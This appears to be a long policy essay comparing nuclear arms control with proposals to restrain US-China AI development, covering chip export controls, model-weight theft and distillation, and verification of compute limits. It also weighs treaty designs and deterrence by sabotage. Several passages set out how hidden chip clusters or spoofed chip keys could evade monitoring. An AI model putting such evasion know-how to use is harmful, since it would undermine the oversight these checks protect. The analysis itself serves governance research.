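An AI developer's finished product is a file. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An audit can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the store is 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so checking for missing stock would not reveal the theft.

The closest nuclear counterpart to stealing a model's weights is Khan's theft of centrifuge designs, but a government with designs must still build a plant and make the material. A thief who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights, and Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a company's systems to steal its weights.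 Secrecy failed even at Los Alamos, where Soviet spies got the design of the plutonium bomb. In a work Hatz discusses, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that rivals would stay close behind an AI project with security as good as that at Los Alamos.

Often nobody has to steal a model's weights, because developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish them for anyone to download and cannot take them back. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier, using other measures, it had put the lag at about a year. The three-month figure is now more than a year old, and it may understate the lag, since developers can tune a model to do well on standard tests. Still, it supports Horowitz and Kahn's warning that a government may not need the most advanced chips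 if free models are good enough for most of its purposes.

Published weights may also contain evidence of smuggling. A study described by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest the developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the method is reliable, investigators could learn which chips a company used without visiting it.

A developer can also imitate a rival's model without seeing its weights. In a method called distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fake accounts. The imitator still needs chips, but it avoids much of the costly work of discovering what to teach its model. Fissile material can't be copied this way. Anthropic can close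 suspicious accounts, but it can't shut out every imitator while it sells access to the public.

Chips still matter after a model's weights have leaked. A few servers can run one copy of the model, but a government that wants millions of copies to write software or attack computer networks needs large data centres. Controls on chips can therefore limit how much a rival does with a copied model, even though they can't prevent copying.

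### How much time controls can buy

Defenders of chip controls can accept most of these objections, because they only need to slow China's progress towards advanced AI long enough for something else to happen, not stop it for ever. Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. The nuclear record also supports this more modest aim.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how long the delay might be. Let k be the factor by which controls reduce a rival's compute, and g the factor by which its effective compute grows each year, counting both new chips and better algorithms. The delay in years is

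ln(k) / ln(g)

If the rival's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, g is 7.5. Controls that left it with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had would set it back by

ln(10) / ln(7.5) = 1.14 years, or about 14 months

By the same formula, preventing all the smuggling up to the end of 2025 would have delayed China by much less. If smuggled chips were a third of China's compute, k is 1.5 and the delay is about two and a half months. The formula assumes that the rival learns about better algorithms as soon as everyone else does and that capability depends only on effective compute. The delay is shorter if the rival can also imitate the leader's models, and could be longer if it can't assemble enough chips in one place for a large training run.

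Fourteen months is much less than the two decades between Iran's first centrifuge designs and its first large-scale enrichment. It might be enough to test a dangerous model properly or to negotiate limits, but only if the leading country uses the time that way. If American companies spend it training stronger models as fast as they can, the controls will have preserved their lead without making anyone more careful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chip controls could lengthen that period, but a longer halt would need China's agreement. Trump announced at his press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what they would restrict.

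## Checking whether a rival keeps an AI agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would have to check where the other's advanced chips are, what they are used for, and whether researchers are still working on anything the agreement bans. Most proposals concentrate on the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that outsiders can measure computing power and that only a few companies have much of it. Algorithms and data are much harder to check because people can copy them without anyone noticing.

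### The limits in one draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough to show what inspectors would have to check.

| Activity | Limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of a finished model (post-training) | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
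| Keeping chips outside monitored sites | At most the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s |

Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so the lower limit would apply to every current model. The 16-chip limit covers chips in one place and chips in different places that have a fast connection or work together on one task. Otherwise an owner could avoid the limit by spreading a cluster over several buildings.

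*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for checking AI agreements. Four of them limit the computing used to train a model. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and the other three set it at 10^25 or 10^27. A ban at 10^27 would be easier to police than one at 10^24, because a violator would need a thousand times as much computing. The lower limit leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but many more groups could break it.

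### Finding the chips

Governments could register each new chip at the factory and follow it through packaging, sale and installation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for some years because so few companies make the leading chips and their memory. If governments could not track a factory's output, they could shut the factory down. Inspectors would need the same access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips as to other chip factories.

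Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which it had traced 15.7 million to their owners. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific data centres, although it was looking only for large data centres.

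Once a chip is on the register, inspectors can visit it or ask for a live video tour of the data centre. They could also measure how long the chip takes to answer a message, which limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a trusted server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km of that server, so it cannot be in China. A slow reply is inconclusive, since the network may be busy. The method also fails if someone has extracted the secret key that identifies the chip and put it in another machine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this technique as new but not invasive, and site visits as established but invasive. It suggests using export controls to test methods that a wider agreement might need later.

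Satellites can find large data centres that nobody has declared. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

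Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which is unusual, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A hundred chips use about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. Inspectors would also need the electricity companies to cooperate, whereas a government can use its satellites without asking anyone.

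Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits on computing get lower. They accept that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government that tried hard could perhaps hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### How long a hidden cluster needs

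As with plutonium, what matters is whether inspectors find out in time to do something about it. The draft by Scher and colleagues rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose each one does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of that rating. Sixteen hidden chips would then take about five years to reach the draft's main limit, but a thousand would need only

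10^24 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about a month

| Hidden chips | What outsiders could see | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Nothing; they fit in two servers | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 7 hours | 3 days |

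The 16-chip limit makes sense on these figures, since five years gives other governments plenty of time to notice. A cluster of 1,000 chips is the hardest case, because it is too small for satellites to pick out reliably and could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. If informants and other sources gave inspectors a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a hidden site, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding the 100-chip cluster before it reached that total, but only a 10 per cent chance of finding the 1,000-chip cluster in time.

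Inspectors therefore need to catch a large cluster while its owner is still buying chips and installing power, because those steps take much longer than training. A higher limit would also give them more time. Ten thousand chips would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and even 100,000 would need more than nine months. These times will shrink as chips get faster, and better algorithms will let developers achieve more with the same number of operations.

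### What the chips are doing

Most chips would be in data centres that their owners had declared. Inspectors there would have to distinguish banned training from permitted work, such as running an existing model for customers. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first. Cameras could show whether anyone had moved or rewired the chips, and meters could record power use and network traffic.

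Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow connections between groups of chips, and seal the cabinets so that nobody could add faster connections unnoticed. The distinction between training and answering questions has become less clear, though, because developers now train models partly on answers the models produce themselves.

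Chip makers could also build the controls into the chips. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, or it might keep a signed record of the programs it had run. This would need fewer inspectors, but each government would have to trust that the other had not hidden something else in the chip. China already worries about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200s it is allowed to buy.

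Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it, a method that Koopmanschap and Barten credit to the researcher Yonadav Shavit. At regular intervals, the developer saves the model's weights and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. The developer also gives them a fingerprint of the training data. It is practically impossible to make a different file with the same fingerprint, so the developer cannot substitute one later. Inspectors then choose an interval at random, load the weights saved at its start, train on the declared data and check whether the result matches the weights saved at its end. The match only has to be close, because chips can round numbers slightly differently.

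If a tenth of the intervals were false, 22 random checks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, as with containers of plutonium. In a run divided into 10,000 intervals, those checks would add only about 0.2 per cent to the computing.

Repeating part of a run can confirm that the developer did the declared work, but not that the chips did nothing else. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, an unexplained tenth of the computing time is as much as 1,000 chips running full-time, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. Inspectors would need power and network records to account for that time.

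A government could also refuse to let inspectors into a suspected site, as North Korea did in 1993. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites and places where others suspect cheating. Under Article III, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve these inspections by consensus. This seems to let either country block an inspection of its own site, although the other would probably treat a refusal as a sign of cheating.

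### Interviews, informants and a ban on research

Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods. This is much harder to check because a lot of the research needs only a few people and a small number of chips. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, ask what they were working on, and look into why a well-known researcher had stopped publishing or changed jobs. Governments could also protect and reward whistleblowers.

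One informant can make a great difference, as the scientist who told the CIA about Taiwan's bomb programme did. But employees of a secret Chinese project would take a much greater risk by talking to foreign inspectors than employees of an American company would by talking to a journalist. A lack of reports from China would therefore be weak evidence that it had no secret project.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests looking for the results of banned research. New algorithms are most useful in large training runs, so inspectors could examine the code of every monitored run for unfamiliar methods. If the agreement limited training on text written by AI, they could use software to check the training data for it. These checks wouldn't work in a secret data centre, but they would stop a developer from using a banned discovery on its largest declared clusters.

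Researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking whether the United States would have to revoke the passports of its AI researchers and chip engineers.

### What could be ready, and when

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published by Oxford University's Martin School in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement governments could check. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming, for example, that developers could train large models across many small data centres and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work.

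| Agreement | If governments tried it today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or supplying chips | Checkable, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Checkable | Checkable |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | Not checkable | Perhaps checkable |
| Regulating what data centres compute | Not checkable | Checkable |
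| Regulating AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues' main finding is that governments could check many agreements without speculative technology. They think a few years of intense work could be enough to make rules on training and running models in data centres checkable. They are much less hopeful about checking AI in drones and other weapons, since few armed forces would let a rival examine them. They also find that research and policy changes made now could reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

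The time needed depends mainly on where the monitoring hardware goes. With focused work, engineers might design and install devices outside the chips, such as in network equipment, in as little as several months. New functions inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the world's stock of chips. A suspicious government might still reject these functions, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors and interviews are quicker to arrange, but Harack and colleagues do not think an agreement should depend mainly on them.

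These estimates assume an effort that has barely begun. In the same month, Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warned that the remaining research problems needed "significant progress" before governments could check such rules with confidence. A year later, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) described a pilot system for repeating computations on one rack of H200s. Amodo, a hardware company, builds such systems and so has an interest in promoting them. It also described a test site run by a startup, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures as well as its successes. This work is useful, but a pilot on one rack is far smaller than a system covering all the data centres of two rival countries.

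### Why governments refuse inspection

Governments sometimes refuse inspections even when they are not cheating, because any inspection thorough enough to show that they are complying would also reveal enough to give a rival a military advantage. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main obstacle to limiting weapons of any kind.

In their model, a government decides in each period whether to arm in secret. Let λ be the chance that it succeeds in that period, τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, k the cost of the attempt, G the gain from success, and S the most the other side can offer for compliance. If future gains count as much as present ones, a deal can hold when

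[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Suppose λ is 10 per cent, k is 1, G is 50 and S is 10, which makes the right side 4. If satellites and spies give a 20 per cent chance of detection, the left side is 2.8, so the government will cheat. If inspectors raise the chance to 60 per cent, the left side is 6.4, so it will comply.

But inspectors may also learn where to bomb, whom to recruit as spies or how weak the country's forces are. If they learn enough, the inspecting government may do better by attacking or building more weapons than by keeping the deal. The other government can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out.

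Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. In the 1990s, Iraq had given up its illegal weapons but still obstructed inspections, because it thought the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces for fear of revealing how weak they were. The most successful agreement of that time limited large warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own, and agreed to inspections only in the few cases where inspectors would see little else.

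AI data centres are difficult to monitor because the same chips may serve a chatbot in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes that a monitor might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading company organises its training.

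### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Harack and colleagues propose reducing this problem by having computers do most of the inspecting. While a data centre works, trusted hardware makes fingerprints of the code, data and model weights. The developer later sends encrypted copies to a neutral data centre that both governments help build and guard. Computers there confirm that the copies match the fingerprints and test whether the work broke any rules, and only the result leaves the building.

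The fingerprints could come from confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that keeps data encrypted during processing and can certify which program ran. They could also come from devices on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, even if there is no processor that both sides trust. The method provides evidence for later checks, but other tools are still needed to determine whether the work complied.

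Such methods could ease the trade-off considerably, since a foreign inspector would not have to read a company's code. Harack and colleagues concede that no system will be perfect, and that they don't know how hard or expensive the network version would be at scale. People would still have to inspect the buildings to make sure no cable bypassed the monitoring devices.

Daley objects that even very narrow answers reveal something when there are many of them. A long series of certificates could show how often a company runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. Better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder, because as analysis improves, a government has more reason to withhold data, which leaves the other side less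 certain and more likely to demand access.

Privacy-preserving methods will leak some information, but they should be compared with other forms of inspection. A certificate that reveals when a training run ended is much less dangerous than an inspector who has seen the code. These methods probably make more agreements possible, provided they can withstand attack by a government, which nobody has yet shown.

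### What Baker thinks preparation could achieve

In a 2023 study of nuclear inspection, Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI agreements would be no harder than those governments had managed with nuclear weapons. This conclusion covers only the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips that have built-in monitoring mechanisms.

Baker compares each problem with its nuclear counterpart. Disclosing the locations of data centres would be sensitive, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. A lack of legal precedents would matter less if governments began with a limited system and expanded it, as they did with nuclear inspections. The superpowers, for example, accepted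 inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

Much preparation is needed. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments would have to set up a partial inspection system before they urgently needed a full one. Harack and colleagues' doubts about new on-chip mechanisms therefore count against Baker's version in particular, though devices outside the chips might serve some of the same purposes.

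Baker's standard is also fairly easy to meet, because a problem counts as manageable if any nuclear agreement succeeded despite a similar or worse problem. An AI agreement would have to cope with all the problems together, and Baker expects governments to tolerate less burden from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons, at least while they think AI is less of a threat. The comparison is a good answer to people who say verification is impossible, but it doesn't show that verification will be ready in time.

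### Auditors inside the companies

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The next week, Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argued in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that governments need not wait for new tools. They said the United States and China could instead put inspectors inside each other's AI companies.

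They call this whole-lab inspection. Inspectors would work in the offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of chip use. AI systems could search the records for anything suspicious. Most AI companies already log their experiments in detail, so Choussat and Khoja think a company would find it very hard to hide a forbidden training run from inspectors. Inspectors could also detect violations that a count of operations would miss, such as AI systems designing their successors without human supervision.

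Choussat and Khoja answer the worry about secrets by arguing that few are left to protect. Employees change companies and publish research, and governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. They add that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

The warhead comparison is weak because warhead inspectors mostly made simple counts and measurements and did not learn how to build a better warhead. An inspector who can read all of an AI company's code would learn how to build a better model. If the agreement then collapsed, the country that had been behind would have caught up. A company that handed over all its secrets would also give away more than one that lost some of them to spies. Companies do not yet give even their own countries' auditors this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that in the best current outside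 assessments, no independent auditors made extensive use of non-public information.

Inspectors at the known companies would not see an undeclared cluster elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for one by comparing chip makers' sales records with the declared chips and by checking satellite images and electricity use. These checks might reveal 100,000 missing chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that they could easily miss 1,000.

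Daley's article, published two weeks later, does not discuss whole-lab inspection, but it contains the sceptics' main reply, that the political will to accept inspectors depends partly on what they would see. He recalls the negotiations of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, and neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

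Choussat and Khoja are probably right that human inspectors could enforce detailed rules at known companies without new inventions. But they propose the most intrusive kind of inspection, which Coe and Vaynman's argument implies governments are most likely to refuse. Governments could make it easier to accept by keeping military and intelligence work in separate buildings, as Harack and colleagues advise for AI facilities in general. They would then need another way to check the chips in those buildings.

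## What kind of bargain could restrain AI rivals

Inspectors can tell each government whether its rival is keeping an AI agreement, but both governments also need a reason to make the agreement and stay in it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five leading nuclear powers keep their weapons and restrained everyone else, whereas an AI agreement between the United States and China would have to restrain the countries leading in AI.

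There is little precedent for major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they have no substitute. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, listed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of this.

The table compares four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Nuclear precedent | Proposal for AI | Weakest point |
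|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders restrain everyone else | The NPT | "NPT+" and "Chips for Peace" | The leaders can go on racing each other |
| Leaders limit each other | SALT, INF and New START | The draft by Scher and colleagues | The country that is ahead has to give up its lead |
| An international body holds the technology | The Baruch Plan, which failed | An international AI monopoly | A rival might gain control of the body |
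| Each leader threatens to sabotage the other | Mutual assured destruction | "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" | Nobody can be sure when to attack, or whether an attack would work |

### Restraining everyone else

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the name NPT+ for an arrangement that bans the spread of a technology, sets rules for the few countries that have it, and has those countries compensate the others for going without. For AI, a few countries could keep large clusters of chips to themselves and let everyone else use their models over the internet. Customers would get most of the economic benefit without having the models' weights.

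Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar bargain, Chips for Peace, in 2024. As Hatz summarises it, members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed out. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. That programme is also a warning, because according to Asterisk it helped many countries towards making bomb fuel. Selling access to a model is safer than exporting chips, since the supplier can cut off a customer who misuses it.

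A club like this is the easiest of the four arrangements to set up because the strongest countries keep their position. It can also survive some cheating because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, the tenth country to get the bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first. And tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than monitoring what a rival does in its data centres.

But the members of such a club tend to weaken it. Their companies want to sell to the excluded countries, and their governments make exceptions for friends. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Once the Soviet threat had gone, they replaced it with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States has licensed H200 sales to China while the rivalry is still intense, so commercial pressure can weaken controls even when the threat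 remains.

NPT+ also does nothing to stop the leaders from racing each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ would be enough only if AI became less risky as it matured. For example, developers might learn to build systems that reliably do what they intend, and have little to gain from building any other kind. If more powerful systems stayed both tempting and dangerous, NPT+ would reduce the number of countries taking the risk, but the leaders would go on taking it.

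American policy also applies non-proliferation to China, the other leader in AI, whereas the NPT worked with both superpowers as recognised nuclear powers. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' (2025) view that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States is still trying to hold China back with chip controls, and would probably have to relax that aim before China would help it restrain anyone else.

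### Limiting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually limit their own arsenals.

| Treaty | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

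Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the later cuts by diminishing returns. Suppose a country has 2,000 warheads and 500 of them would survive a surprise attack. Those 500 are enough to destroy the attacker, so another 500 would add very little. Each superpower could therefore accept a limit without becoming much less safe.

It is unclear whether AI will ever reach such a point. If a better model mainly helps a country do the same work more cheaply, the gains may level off. But if it also speeds up the research that produces the next model, each advance makes the following one more valuable, and a country gives up more the longer it accepts a limit.

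SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. AI developers could respond to a cap on computing in the same way, by improving their algorithms. This is a good argument for the research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft, though they would be hard to check.

Other treaties that look like precedents covered weapons the great powers could do without. Britain's analysts thought biological weapons added "negligible" deterrence beyond that of the hydrogen bomb, and the 1972 convention that bans them has no provisions for checking compliance. The Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year limited missile defences that did not work well, and the United States left it once such defences began to look practical.

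The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder case for Emery-Xu and colleagues, because it limited battleships, the strongest weapons at sea, and held for more than a decade. But rivals could count battleships from outside, and navies could spend their money on cruisers and submarines, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty also capped ships that navies already knew how to build, and governments find it harder to give up something they do not yet understand. At Reykjavik in 1986, for example, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating their nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over whether to confine American research on missile defence to the laboratory.

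Scher and colleagues want their limits to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. One sign that this point had been reached might be that researchers had spent years solving problems in making AI do what people intend. They propose introducing the limits in stages, and accept that the political will for them does not yet exist.

The country that is ahead has the least reason to agree to limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that anyone could offer the United States or China enough to make it give up a large lead. They think limits would be easiest to agree on while neither country knows who would win the race. Leaders also overestimate how long a lead will last, as President Truman did when he insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build a bomb.

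They also worry that a cap could make things worse by keeping several countries just below a dangerous level, so that if the agreement collapsed, all of them would start racing from nearly the same position. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes, races between closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous. This is a reason to set the cap well below the level people fear, so that a country that broke the agreement would need a long time to reach that level. Because the leaders in AI are already close together without a cap, the worry is a weak argument for having none.

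Countries that never signed a bilateral limit can also undermine it. The United States left the INF Treaty mainly because it accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, but American officials also complained that China was free to build the same kind. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) attributes the recent treaty collapses to a wider breakdown in relations between the powers. When Trump, Putin and Xi met in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to NPR's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

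### Giving the technology to an international body

In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by American officials and scientists, rejected the idea of relying on inspectors to control atomic energy. It concluded that there was "no prospect of security" in such a system while nations remained rivals, and that governments would argue endlessly about which activities were peaceful. It proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium and thorium mines and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Any country that built its own enrichment plant would then be in violation, and nobody would need to prove what the plant was for. The long dispute over Iran's enrichment suggests that the report was right about this.

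Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, adding penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the new controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and forgo a bomb of its own. Moscow proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before the controls were set up. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

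Hatz summarises two explanations for the failure. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Andrei Gromyko, who argued the Soviet case at the UN, later wrote that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. According to a passage quoted in Asterisk, Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

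Gromyko was writing four decades later and had reasons to present the Soviet refusal as sensible. If he was right, a fairer draft would not have saved the plan. But the plan was still flawed, because the Soviet Union would have had to give up its programme first and trust the Americans to disarm afterwards. North Korea later objected to disarming on much the same grounds.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the idea is worth reconsidering for AI. One international organisation would develop the most capable models and share the benefits among its members. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody else had enough chips to compete, but they would not have to judge what each national data centre was doing. The organisation might also get so far ahead that no country thought it worth trying to catch up.

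Engineers might be able to reduce the problem of trust. A large training run could require a digital key from each government, so that neither could start one alone. The members could also put the data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. The second idea is crude but needs no new cryptography.

An AI monopoly would probably meet the same objections as the Baruch Plan. China would suspect an organisation built around American companies and chips, and the United States would be reluctant to share its best models with China. Smaller countries would fear that the two would run it for their own benefit. The American government would also have to take the technology from private companies first, whereas in 1946 it already owned its nuclear programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered plans that would normally have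 seemed naive. A shock like that of the atomic bomb might lead governments to discuss an AI monopoly, but the plans of the 1940s never got beyond discussion.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a plan that needs no organisation or treaty. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. In Hatz's summary, a country that tried to dominate the others with superintelligence would expect them to attack its AI infrastructure, which might deter it from trying. The plan is attractive because rivals don't have to trust each other, and large data centres are easy to see and damage.

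Critics object that the threat is much less certain than nuclear retaliation. A government can hardly fail to notice a nuclear attack, and it responds after the event with weapons built to survive. To stop a superintelligence project, it would have to strike first, on a guess about how close the rival was. Several things then have to go right. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that it recognises the danger in time, a 50 per cent chance that it dares to attack a nuclear-armed country, and a 50 per cent chance that the attack works:

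0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

The rival then has an 85 per cent chance of finishing. It should go ahead unless its loss from being stopped would be more than about 5.7 times its gain from succeeding (0.85 / 0.15). A government that expected to dominate the world would hardly be deterred by the possible loss of some data centres. The numbers are invented, but a threat that depends on several uncertain steps is always weaker than it would be if it depended on only one of them.

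The record of attacks on nuclear sites also suggests that an attack mostly delays a weapons programme, and that the targeted state learns to hide it. Model weights are easier to hide than enriched uranium because a developer can keep copies in several places. Fear of attack would encourage governments to bury or disperse their data centres and keep inspectors out.

Baum and colleagues (2022), also cited by Hatz, use deterrence for the opposite purpose. They suggest that AI powers could live in relative peace if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. The two ideas conflict, because a believable threat of retaliation makes the threat of sabotage less believable.

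Sabotage may be more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. Scher and colleagues would let treaty members disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions had failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require data centres to stay visible and vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly banned deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites. If an AI treaty had such rules, an attacker could point to the one the other country had broken. That would make the threat of sabotage more believable, though carrying it out would still be dangerous.

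### When a member leaves

A government has no reason to cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than what it would gain. A country that leaves openly, as North Korea did, is certain to be noticed, so only the penalty and the gain matter. With AI, the penalty may have to come very quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that one violation could make a country so powerful that nobody could punish it afterwards.

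Let c be what sanctions cost the country each month, m the number of months it needs to build the decisive system, and d the delay before sanctions begin. If nobody can punish it once it has succeeded, the total penalty is

S = c × (m − d)

Suppose the gain is 50 and sanctions impose a penalty of 5 a month, starting two months after a country leaves. A country that needs 14 months to build the system would face a total penalty of 60, so it would do better to stay. If it had gathered enough chips to finish in eight months, the penalty would be only 30, and it would leave. Limits on chip stockpiles therefore help enforce an agreement even after a country has left it. A notice period like the NPT's three months helps only if other governments have their sanctions ready and the country has to stay within the limits until the period ends.

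A response as slow as the Security Council's to North Korea would be useless against a country that needed only months.

Enforcement is much easier if Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI's strategic value grows gradually. A country that left the agreement would never escape punishment, so it would be better off staying as long as sanctions harmed it more each month than leaving benefited it. But gradual growth would also give governments less reason to make such a demanding agreement.

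### Who could be the next North Korea?

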